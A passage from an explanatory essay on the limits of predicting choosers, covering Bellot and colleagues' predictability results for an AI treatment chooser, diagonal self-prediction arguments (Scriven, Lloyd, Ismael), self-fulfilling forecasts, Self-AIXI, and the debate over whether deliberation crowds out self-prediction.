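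Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit agreed that human ability doesn't limit what these models can learn, but still thought the argument for it was faulty. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of defending this modest claim while promoting a stronger one, that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers had stopped training models only to predict human text.

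The primes example does support the modest claim that training keeps rewarding better predictions after a model has matched the ability of the people who wrote the text. But a model that can't factor the product loses only a little by spreading its guesses over numbers of the right length, and it can still get the second prime by dividing the product by the first. So the example shows what perfect prediction would require, but not what a trained predictor will learn.

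### An agent in a new setting

A predictor with enough computing time could predict a pseudorandom chooser. Bellot and colleagues study a case in which extra time wouldn't be enough, because the chooser's observed behaviour is consistent with several different choices in a new situation.

The proofs assume that an agent has a model of how the world works, including what causes what, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each action in the familiar setting are correct. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, but sees the circumstances, the actions and the resulting utility, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has tried every action often enough to show what that action does.

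In the familiar setting, the observer can calculate which action is best. In a new setting, Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure is in one of two ranges, which we can also call 0 and 1. The AI and the observer both know these results:

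| Blood pressure and outcome | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range 1, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Range 1, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Range 0, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Range 0, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Now suppose all the patients also take a second drug, which moves everyone's blood pressure into range 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

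The table gives the answer only for the 40% of patients who would have been in range 1 anyway. The other 60% may differ from them in ways that nobody measured, such as their attitude to health, so they may respond differently. If the AI believes that everyone in this 60% would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, it expects treatment 0 to cure 20% + 60% = 80% of all patients and treatment 1 to cure 40%. With the opposite belief, it expects treatment 0 to cure 20% and treatment 1 to cure everyone. The AI may therefore favour treatment 0 by up to 40 percentage points or treatment 1 by up to 80, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

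In general, the observer has to compare the worst case for one action with the best case for another. If the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the theorem says that one can rule out treatment $d^*$ exactly when some other treatment $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(\text{recovers},z) > P_{d^*}(\text{recovers},z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the blood pressure range that the drug brings about, and the probabilities come from the familiar setting. The term $1-P_{d^*}(z)$ is the share of patients about whom the record contains no information. In the example, half of the range-1 patients recover with treatment 0 and all of them recover with treatment 1. With these rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients are naturally in range 1. There are only two treatments, so the AI is then strongly predictable.

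If the inequality fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues show how to construct two models that fit the whole record, one in which $d^*$ is best and one in which it isn't. More observations of the same kind can't help, but observations from other settings in which the agent is grounded can, because they narrow the range of models the agent might have.

The limits change if the assumptions do:

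| What the observer assumes | Largest possible lead of treatment 0 | Largest possible lead of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the familiar setting are exactly right | 40 points | 80 points |
| Its beliefs may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | about 55 | about 88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of measured recoveries | 64 | 82 |
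| It knows only that blood pressure now works differently, and not how | 100 | 100 |

In the last case, the record gives no information about the choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that this is always so if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but nothing is known about how. Data on the new patients may help. If the observer and the AI know that 90% of them are in range 1, instead of 40%, treatment 0's largest possible lead falls to 55 points, but this still isn't enough to predict the choice. An agent that only approximately maximizes utility is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an action only if another one is better by some minimum amount.

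These limits apply to what an observer can prove when the agent might hold any belief that fits the record, however odd. Someone who knew that such systems usually expect new patients to respond like the old ones could predict treatment 1 with some confidence, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the record, for instance from watching similar systems in other new situations. Knowing the agent's preferences among the actions in the familiar setting wouldn't help either, since the observer could already calculate them from the results.

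### Why hard optimization may never show in a record

Observers who don't know the chooser's goal have even more freedom to explain what they see. Economists usually infer a consumer's goal from purchases. Complexity theorists have objected that a consumer with certain goals would have to solve intractable problems to buy the best bundle of goods. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, reply that the theory requires only that purchases maximize *some* utility function. They prove that if a data set is consistent with at least one utility function, it is also consistent with one that a consumer can maximize in strongly polynomial time. According to their companion note, *Complexity and economics* (2011), that function is easy to maximize for every budget, including those that aren't in the data.

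The bag with items A to D gives a rough idea of how this is possible. Suppose the observer knows the weights but not the values, and has seen the chooser pack A at limits of 6, 7 and 8, and A and B at 11, 12 and 13. A chooser with a ranked list would do the same. It ranks A and B together first, A alone second and everything else below, and takes the highest-ranked packing that fits. A similar list exists for any finite record in which each choice was strictly the best available, provided that the choices don't contradict each other. One only has to rank every chosen option above the others that were available at the time. (Economists usually also assume that consumers prefer more to less, and the construction then needs more care.)

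Inconsistent purchases can therefore show that a consumer isn't optimizing, but purchases can't show that a consumer is solving hard problems. The difficulty of optimizing also isn't a reason to reject the theory as a description of the data. A grant proposal on this research, reproduced on Grantome, distinguishes using a model to describe data from claiming that people actually follow it.

The result doesn't make the next choice easy to predict. The exact optimizer and the rule-of-thumb packer fit the same record, and at a limit of 10 the chooser with the list packs only A, unlike either of them. The easy utility function depends on the data, so an observer may need a different one after every new choice.

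Some predictions follow from the record of past choices without any optimizing. Everything that fits at a limit of 12 also fits at 13, so someone who has seen the chooser pick A and B at 13 knows it will pick them at 12 too. At a limit of 10, where A and B don't fit together, the choice seen at 8 rules out B, C or D alone but leaves five possibilities: A alone and the four pairs that fit.

The result also doesn't apply if the observer knows the goal. If every item has its value printed on it, following the ranked list no longer counts as optimizing when it misses a better packing. Someone who keeps finding the best packing for large, difficult bags then shows an ability that the list doesn't explain. Echenique and colleagues claim the result only for consumer theory, and offer their approach as a way to ask the same question about other economic theories.

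A chooser may be easy to describe as an optimizer after the fact but unpredictable beforehand. For example, suppose a shopper is offered two new products every day, never sees either again, and chooses between them with a pseudorandom function. Because no product appears twice, any series of choices is consistent with preferring every product chosen so far to every product rejected. But no efficient observer without the function's secret key can predict tomorrow's choice noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

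## Proofs about the limits of predicting oneself

A pseudorandom chooser prevents observers from predicting its choices by keeping its key secret. A chooser without secrets can also defeat a predictor if the chooser learns the forecast before acting. An agent that forecasts its own decision is always in this position, because it knows the forecast as soon as it has made it.

### A program that does the opposite

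Suppose a predictor takes any program and any input, and says whether the program will answer yes or no. We can number all programs and put the forecasts in a table, which might begin like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | no | no |
| Program 3 | yes | no | yes |

A contrary program takes a number k, runs the predictor on program k with input k, and answers the opposite of the forecast. The forecasts on the table's diagonal are yes, no, yes, so the contrary program answers no, yes, no.

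The contrary program must have a number too, say 70. On input 70, it asks the predictor how program 70 will answer on input 70, which is a question about itself. If the forecast is yes it answers no, and if the forecast is no it answers yes. In symbols, let f(d, k) be the forecast for program d on input k, and let the contrary program compute

$$g(k)=\text{NOT } f(k,k)$$

Suppose a predictor f gives a yes-or-no forecast, f(n, n), of what program n will output when given its own number as input. A contrary program g takes n, waits for this forecast, and outputs the opposite. If g is itself program n, a correct forecast would have to satisfy f(n, n) = g(n) = NOT f(n, n), which is impossible. The predictor can avoid a false forecast by never replying, but then g waits forever and the predictor never reports that it will.

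The argument still works if programs have a time limit. Suppose each program gets 1,000 steps, and giving no answer in that time counts as no. Anyone can now find a program's answer by running it for 1,000 steps. But if the predictor needs only 900 steps to predict the contrary program, that program has time to run the predictor and give the opposite answer. If the predictor needs 2,000 steps, the program runs out of time before it gets the forecast. Its answer then counts as no, and the predictor can correctly say no. So any predictor that finishes early enough for the contrary program to reverse its forecast is wrong about that program.

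*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) takes this timed version from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. If programs have a time limit T, which may grow with the length of the input, no method can predict all of them correctly and always finish within T. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that time proportional to T² is enough to compute the contrary program's answers.

These proofs don't limit a predictor that keeps its forecast secret and has more time. If the contrary program consults one predictor, someone who sees that predictor's forecast can predict the program perfectly by reversing the forecast. The program does no difficult optimization, and it is hard to predict only for a predictor whose forecast it can use.

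### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Philosophers came to similar conclusions by thinking about physics. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, because a predicting computer is itself a physical system. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, he distinguished determinism, the claim that the past and the laws of nature fix the future, from the claim that science can predict that future.

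In 1960, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that believing a forecast of your own choice can invalidate it. Suppose an observer examines Ann's brain and correctly calculates that she will order tea, provided she never hears the forecast. Believing the forecast would change the state of her brain, so the calculation would no longer apply. The forecast can therefore be true for the observer without binding Ann, who could make it false by taking it into account.

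Michael Scriven considered a chooser who cares more about not being predicted than about which option he gets. Suppose Ben values tea at 3 and coffee at 1, and gets an extra 5 if he does something Ann didn't predict. He will then choose whichever drink she didn't predict.

Ann can't solve this by keeping her forecast secret if Ben has all her information and enough time to repeat her calculation. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven 1965) gives a short proof. If Ann's information implied that Ben would choose tea, he would work this out and choose coffee, so some of her information would be false. If all her information is true, it therefore can't imply which drink he will choose. Ann can't get around this by foreseeing his switch and reversing her forecast, because Ben repeats that step too and acts against her final prediction.

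An onlooker who knows Ann's forecast can predict that Ben won't do what she expects. With two options, the onlooker then knows which one Ben will choose, but with a hundred, the onlooker can rule out only one. Ben may also want to defeat the onlooker. Scriven notes that a chooser with n options can defeat n − 1 predictors.

Ben could instead choose at random, which requires no knowledge of Ann. If he has n options, she then guesses correctly with probability 1/n. Repeating her calculation removes this risk, so if a surprise is worth u to him, he gains u/n more on average than by choosing at random. This gain is half the value of a surprise when he has two options and a tenth when he has ten.

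Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem that a system of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable however often one strengthens it. Similarly, learning more about Ben may let Ann predict things she couldn't before, but if Ben learns the same facts, she will again be unable to predict some of his choices.

### Who finishes calculating first

In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the proof depends on a hidden premise that Ann and Ben both have enough time. Ann needs enough to finish predicting Ben, since otherwise her failure shows only that she was too slow, and Ben needs enough to finish repeating her calculation. But how much time each needs depends on how much the other uses.

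Suppose Ann must do slightly more calculation than Ben to predict him, and Ben must do slightly more than Ann to repeat her forecast. If she can carry out 1,000 steps and he can carry out only 900, she finishes but he never learns the forecast, so he can't act against it. If the limits are reversed, he finishes and she has to guess. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

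In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict, but they also hold that for every chooser there is some predictor with enough time to succeed. The first claim doesn't establish Scriven's conclusion that a single chooser could escape every possible predictor. The timed diagonal argument has the same limit. A contrary program with 1,000 steps defeats a predictor that needs 900, but not one that needs 2,000.

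Scriven could suppose that Ben may put off his choice for as long as he likes, so that no predictor with limited time could stay ahead of him. But if Ben can have unlimited time, so can Ann, and then neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

### Lloyd's theorem and single decisions

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applies the diagonal argument to everything that makes decisions by a process a computer could simulate, including people if the known laws of physics govern their brains. He concludes that any general method for finding out what such deciders will do must sometimes take longer than they take to decide. He thinks this explains why people feel free, since even if physics determines our decisions, we don't know what they will be until we have made them.

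He suggests a test with four questions:

- Do I make decisions?
- Do I make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Those who can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last are likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat makes decisions but is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could pass.

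The theorem shows that each fast method fails on some decider, but not that any particular decision is hard to predict. The proof constructs this decider as a program built around the method, and another method may predict that program easily. A single method may also be much faster than many of the deciders it predicts, as in the Fibonacci example.

Lloyd goes further when he writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as we use to make them. The proof does not cover averages, and his own appendix contains a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and felt that he might order anything. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would. He could have predicted it himself by remembering his earlier lunches.

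### Devices that defy a forecast

The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that Lloyd's explanation has little to do with what makes our own decisions unpredictable to us. Even if you could simulate your decision much faster than you could make it, you could still do something else after seeing the result. Computing speed therefore doesn't matter if you see the result in time to act on it.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light. The box receives a forecast of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. Such a box is easy to build, and anyone can predict what it will do if someone else supplies the forecast. But if the box receives your own forecast, your forecast is one of the causes of what you are trying to predict. You would have to predict your own forecast first and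 then change it.

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* explains that this is compatible with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present and of the laws of nature could calculate the whole future. Three things can't all happen together: the intelligence makes a correct forecast, the box receives it, and the box works properly. An intelligence outside the universe could predict everything, because the box could never receive its forecast. Small measurement errors don't explain the failure. If the box's light depended only on whether a lever was within a certain range, a predictor with slightly inaccurate data could still calculate what the box would do.

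Probabilistic forecasts can fail in the same way. Amanda Askell's post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy if they don't see the forecast. Bob, a rebel, sees it. He doesn't do an action if the machine gives it a probability of at least 50%, and does it otherwise. The machine therefore always gives the actual outcome a probability of at most 50%.

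Askell concludes that deliberation may limit prediction. If agents are free to choose as Bob does, even someone with full information about an agent and its situation can't always predict its choice. She doesn't find this very troubling, because the problem arises only when the forecast influences the action. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that agents can't assign any probabilities to their own actions while deciding.

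A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If we ask a machine, "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays is correct. But if we ask, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Ismael compares a decision to an answer to the first question. If Ann decides on tea, she can't be wrong that she has decided on it, though she may still fail to drink it. She can therefore choose the answer she likes best, while anyone else who wants to predict her decision needs evidence.

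### Forecasts that stay true when announced

Published forecasts can change how people vote. Suppose 62% of voters would support a candidate if there were no polls, but some of them like to help whoever is behind. The candidate loses half a percentage point for each point by which the announced forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster announces 62%, the candidate gets 56%. If the pollster announces 56% instead, the candidate gets 59%.

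There is one forecast that comes true. The actual vote is

$$v(p)=62-\tfrac12(p-50)$$

where p is the announced percentage. Setting v(p) = p gives p = 58, and if the pollster announces 58%, the candidate does get 58%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that public election forecasts can in principle be accurate even if they affect how people vote, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about economic forecasts. If the actual vote changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must come true. On a graph of the actual vote against the forecast vote, with both between 0 and 100%, a continuous curve has to meet the line where the two are equal.

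Scriven pointed out that the vote may jump instead. Suppose a candidate would get 54% without a forecast, but 8% of all voters desert her as soon as a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50% gives her 46%, and any other forecast gives her 54%, so every forecast is wrong. If she started with 60%, a forecast of 52% would come true, because she would still win after losing those voters. Bob's behavior in Askell's example also jumps at 50%, so no probability is right for him.

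The pollster also needs information the voters lack, namely how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. Scriven argued that a single voter with this information and enough money could spoil the forecast.

A public forecast can also stay correct if the chooser randomizes. If Ben follows the toss of a fair coin, Ann's forecast of 50% for each option is right even if he knows it. Scriven objected that a contrary chooser can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as others. If Ann predicts that Ben will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But a forecast of 50% comes true under this rule. To falsify every forecast, Ben needs a discontinuous rule, like Bob's.

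A chooser can also randomize to avoid being predicted. Scriven considers an attacker who may bomb either of two cities, while the defender can protect only one well. If defending the right city works 75% of the time and the attacker chooses at random, the defender succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five possible targets, this falls to 15%. Lewis and Richardson accepted that a randomizing chooser can be as unpredictable as any physical system, but pointed out that this does not support Scriven's main claim, which was supposed to hold even without chance.

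### Agents that use predictions of themselves

An agent that forecasts its own behaviour can use the forecast to plan instead of defying it. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces such an agent, called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward.

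Self-AIXI replaces this search with a model of itself. The self-model, written ζ, is a weighted mixture of strategies the agent might be following, and the agent updates the weights as it observes its own actions. To evaluate an action, the agent estimates how much reward it will get if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as the self-model predicts. After a history h of actions and observations, it chooses

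$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is this estimate for action a.

Suppose an agent chooses between two roads every day. Road X gives a reward of 5. Road Y leads to a junction where turning left gives 2 and turning right gives 10. AIXI would take road Y and turn right. If Self-AIXI expects to turn left 90% of the time, it values road Y at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 and takes road X. But if it ever reached the junction, it would compare 2 with 10 and turn right, contrary to its forecast. It would then assign a higher probability to turning right. Once that probability exceeds 3/8, it values road Y at more than 5 and starts taking it.

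Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but only under additional assumptions. The self-model is supposed to learn from the agent's past choices that it picks what looks best, and to predict that it will continue to do so. But the agent in the example may never visit the junction, and it will keep taking road X unless its experience elsewhere teaches it that it would turn right there. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the convergence proof works only if the self-model's predictions come to match the agent's actual behavior. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove without the original proof's special assumptions that an agent of this kind becomes nearly optimal in the long run if it sometimes acts at random. In the example, a random action would eventually take the agent to the junction.

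Self-prediction also has a version of the grain-of-truth problem. The self-model's forecasts can become accurate only if it gives some weight to the strategy the agent follows, but that strategy depends on the self-model. Catt and colleagues didn't prove that a self-model can meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues independently showed that it can if the agent has a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that can consistently answer questions about programs that use it. Kim and Lee add that an agent with such an oracle must be able to break ties at random.

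Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a similar idea. They search ahead, train a neural network to predict the moves that the search favours, and use the network to guide later searches. Wyeth and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as an extreme case in which the self-model replaces planning entirely. This suggests that a planner can save computation by learning to predict itself, but the convergence proofs don't show how much. They cover only what Self-AIXI does eventually, and Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is impossible to run.

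Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues design have a single model of a "universe" that contains both, so their own actions can be evidence about other agents. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes there is a 90% chance they will act alike, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 if it defects, so it cooperates. Causal decision theorists would defect, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's, and defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

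A single model of this kind can also leave out the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues discuss Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions and observations together, using hypotheses that ordinary programs can at least approximate from below. Its planning is too complex to be one of these hypotheses, and it never learns to predict some sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by using a reflective oracle or their own alternative, a reflective universal inductor.

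Their agents must also never be certain of what they will do. An agent evaluates an action by predicting what it would observe given that it took the action, and the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero if the action has no chance of happening. An agent that was certain it would defect therefore could not predict what would follow if it cooperated. Adding a hypothesis in which everything, including the agent's own behaviour, is completely random prevents this.

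## The argument that deliberating rules out predicting one's own choice

Ann is deciding between tea and coffee. Ben has often seen her order, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that she will have tea. If Ann thinks so too before she has made up her mind, she has an act credence, a probability that an agent assigns to performing an action it is still deciding about. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that she shouldn't have one.

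The thesis is supposed to hold even if Ann, unlike the contrary choosers in the diagonal argument, is happy to do what everyone expects. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell distinguishes this thesis from the claim about contrary choosers.

### What the thesis forbids

Philosophers disagree about how strong the thesis should be. The strongest version is that Ann can't have act credences while she deliberates. Levi claims only that she shouldn't have any she would bet on. He writes that she could assign probabilities to her options without contradicting herself, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. On a still weaker version, Ann may have act credences but may not use them in deciding, so "I'll probably have tea" is no reason to have tea.

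Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, also separates a weak thesis, which rules out only act credences of 0% and 100%, from a strong thesis, which rules out all act credences. He suggests that a defender could think of the mind as having separate parts, so that the part that forms beliefs might keep the 70% without passing it on to the part that chooses.

Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice an agent is making now, because planning often requires predicting one's later choices. In an example from Rabinowicz, a player can end a game at once, which gives him and his partner 9 each, or pass the move to his partner. If the partner ends the game, both get 0. If the partner passes the move back, the player chooses between 10 each and 0 each. He should pass at the start only if he expects that his partner will pass too and that he himself will then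 choose the 10. Self-AIXI, the agent that plans with a model of itself, also predicts only what it will do after its current action when it chooses that action.

### Bets on one's own choice

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains. If Ann would buy or sell it for $4.50, her credence in rain is 45%. For small sums, the ratio of price to prize should be the same whatever the prize.

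Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that this method fails for actions the bettor controls. Suppose tea is worth $4 more to Ann than coffee, and someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she has coffee. The prices and prizes below come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument.

| Price | Prize | Net gain | Coffee with the ticket, compared with tea | Does Ann buy it? |
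|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | $5 | $1 better | Yes |
| $4 | $6 | $2 | $2 worse | No |

Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay. If Ann bet on coffee as she bets on rain, she would want both tickets if her credence were above two thirds, and neither if it were below. Instead she buys only the ticket that would gain her more than $4, because a ticket gives her a reason to have coffee, and only a gain that large outweighs her preference for tea. No single ratio of price to payout describes her bets, so if a credence is just such a ratio, she has no credence about her choice.

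Rabinowicz objects that Ann will pay $10 for the first ticket only if she is sure she will then have coffee. To be sure of that, she must be certain she will choose rationally. But then, before anyone offers her a ticket, she is already certain she will have tea, which even the weak thesis rules out.

He therefore repairs the argument so that it only requires Ann to think it likely that she will buy the ticket and then have coffee. The offer then makes coffee more likely, so her bets can't measure the probability she gave coffee before the offer. But a ticket on what she will drink next Friday would also give her a reason to act, and few philosophers want to rule out credences about next Friday. One could imagine that Ann forgets such a ticket as soon as she has bought it. That would remove the reason in the Friday case, but she has no time to forget a bet on what she is choosing now.

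Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument, but thinks Ann's lack of a betting rate for her present choice shows only that credences aren't always betting rates. Similarly, a drop of water has a temperature even if a warm thermometer would heat it on contact. The philosopher James Joyce gave Levi much the same reply in 2002, arguing that credences about one's present choice are difficult to measure but not incoherent.

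Rabinowicz describes a bet that would measure a person's credences about her own choice. Ann agrees to a price for a ticket that pays $10 if she has coffee, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. The agreement therefore gives her no reason to prefer either drink. If her credence in coffee is 20%, the ticket is worth $2 to her. At a price of $3 she expects to lose a dollar if she has to buy, and at $1 she expects to lose a dollar if she has to sell. She expects no loss either way only at $2, so she would agree only to that price if she judges the agreement by the less favourable of the two expectations. Rabinowicz notes that under Levi's own rule for such cases, she would refuse the agreement even at $2.

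### Levi's argument from certainty

Levi has Ann choose her drink and her bet together. This time the ticket pays $10 if she has tea, which she prefers anyway. At any price below $10, her best plan is to buy the ticket and have tea. The highest price worth paying is therefore $10, so her betting rate for tea is 100%. If this rate is her credence, she is certain that she will have tea.

Levi also holds that an action is a real option for Ann only if she regards it as a serious possibility. If she is certain that she will have tea, coffee is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this by giving up act credences.

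Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, Ann may be willing to have tea and buy the $10 ticket. But if she has any doubt that she will have tea, she shouldn't buy the ticket, because it can't gain her anything and might lose her $10.

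Levi answers that this doubt does not apply to his example, since both the drink and the ticket are up to Ann. Someone who considers the ticket separately, as a bet on something that may or may not happen, is no longer deliberating about the drink, so deliberation cannot be crowding anything out.

Levi is right about the combined choice, but then the 100% reflects only Ann's preference for tea, not how likely she thinks she is to have it. Levi writes that a betting rate in this setting doesn't reveal a degree of belief. He and Rabinowicz thus agree that ordinary bets can't measure act credences, but disagree about whether a credence that can't guide bets is worth having.

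Levi's claim about options is also open to dispute. Rabinowicz mentions a weaker alternative, on which an action isn't an option if the agent believes she wouldn't do it even if she considered it. Ann may be sure that she won't order cocoa only because she doesn't expect to think of it, though she could still order it if she did.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that whether an outcome is certain and whether it depends on us are separate matters. Suppose a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient has no decision to make about it. By contrast, someone may be certain that she will take a job she badly wants. She still has to accept it, and declining would be unreasonable.

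One might object that she is certain only because she has in effect already decided. To address this, Hieronymi considers a woman whose best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgment and believes it too, but the decision is momentous and she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget the forecast, which seems more and more accurate. A defender of Levi could say that adoption is no longer an open question for her. But even though she believes the forecast, she still has to weigh the reasons and decide.

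The argument about options applies only to certainty. An act credence of 70% for choosing tea leaves both tea and coffee open. To rule out that credence, Levi also needs the argument that turns it into 100%, which depends on treating credences as betting rates.

### Whether act credences are useful

Spohn argues more simply that a model of a decision shouldn't contain the agent's act credences, because nobody could work them out from her choices or preferences. To choose between tea and coffee, Ann needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like the results. She then picks the better drink, however likely she was to pick it. When we say things like "I probably won't wear shorts outdoors next winter", Spohn takes us to mean that a situation in which shorts would be the best choice is unlikely to arise.

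Rabinowicz answers that even useless credences might be harmless. If Ann had good evidence for her 70% credence before she began to deliberate, she still has that evidence once she begins, so he sees no reason for her to give the credence up. He also thinks the credence could save her effort, because she can spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

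In some problems, act credences also change what looks best. In the example known as Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the traveller would choose. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. If p is the traveller's credence that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p$$

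In the Death in Damascus problem, a man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death waits in the city where it predicted he would go. Whichever city he chooses, the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. When he is 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, he thinks there is a 74% chance that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. If he becomes only 30% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the chance that Death is there falls to 34%, and Aleppo looks safer. He is indifferent only at 50%. It is hard to describe why he wavers without assigning probabilities to his own choices.

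Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that these examples concern the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to cover. The reply defends Spohn's point about models of rational choice, but it doesn't show that a person who takes time to deliberate has no use for act credences.

Joyce agrees that "I am likely to have tea, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he thinks one can avoid it by leaving act credences out of the calculation of what is best. He thinks act credences are still needed to explain how a decision comes about. As Ann finds reasons for tea, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that Joyce regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling. Each increase in Ann's confidence is evidence that she will have tea, so she needn't base her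 confidence on how often she has had tea before.

### Which decision theories need them

In the evidential decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, an agent judges an action by how probable good and bad outcomes are, given that she performs it. The usual formula for such a conditional probability is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

where A is the action and B an outcome. The denominator is an act credence, and Jeffrey's original theory assigns a probability to every action. Spohn rejects the theory for this reason.

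The problem is easy to fix by treating the conditional probability as basic instead of calculating it from P(A). Ann can be 95% sure that coffee would keep her awake if she drank it, without any opinion about whether she will. This fix doesn't change the theory's recommendations.

Even without direct act credences, an agent may have other credences that imply them. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains $1 million if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open box. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice she makes, and that there is a 58% chance that the million is there. If A is leaving the open box and E is the million being there, then

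$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}=\frac{0.58-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.6$$

So she is committed to an act credence of 60%. Spohn concludes that an agent without act credences can't assign such probabilities to anything she thinks is connected with her choice.

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, they typically need the probability that the million is already there to calculate how much each choice is worth. Levi therefore argues that if deliberating rules out predicting one's own choice, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem, and causal decision theory loses its best-known disagreement with its rivals. A causal theorist can answer that taking both boxes pays more whether or not the million is there, so the exact probability doesn't matter. This answer doesn't work in Death in Damascus, where the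 better city depends on how likely Death is to be in each.

Game theorists have a similar problem if they assume that all players know that everyone is rational, since each player could then work out some of her own choices in advance. Rabinowicz thinks players often need only believe that everyone *else* is rational. But Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium starts from shared probabilities for all combinations of actions, including each player's own, and Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the argument works if players assign no probabilities to their own actions.

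### Credences that disappear

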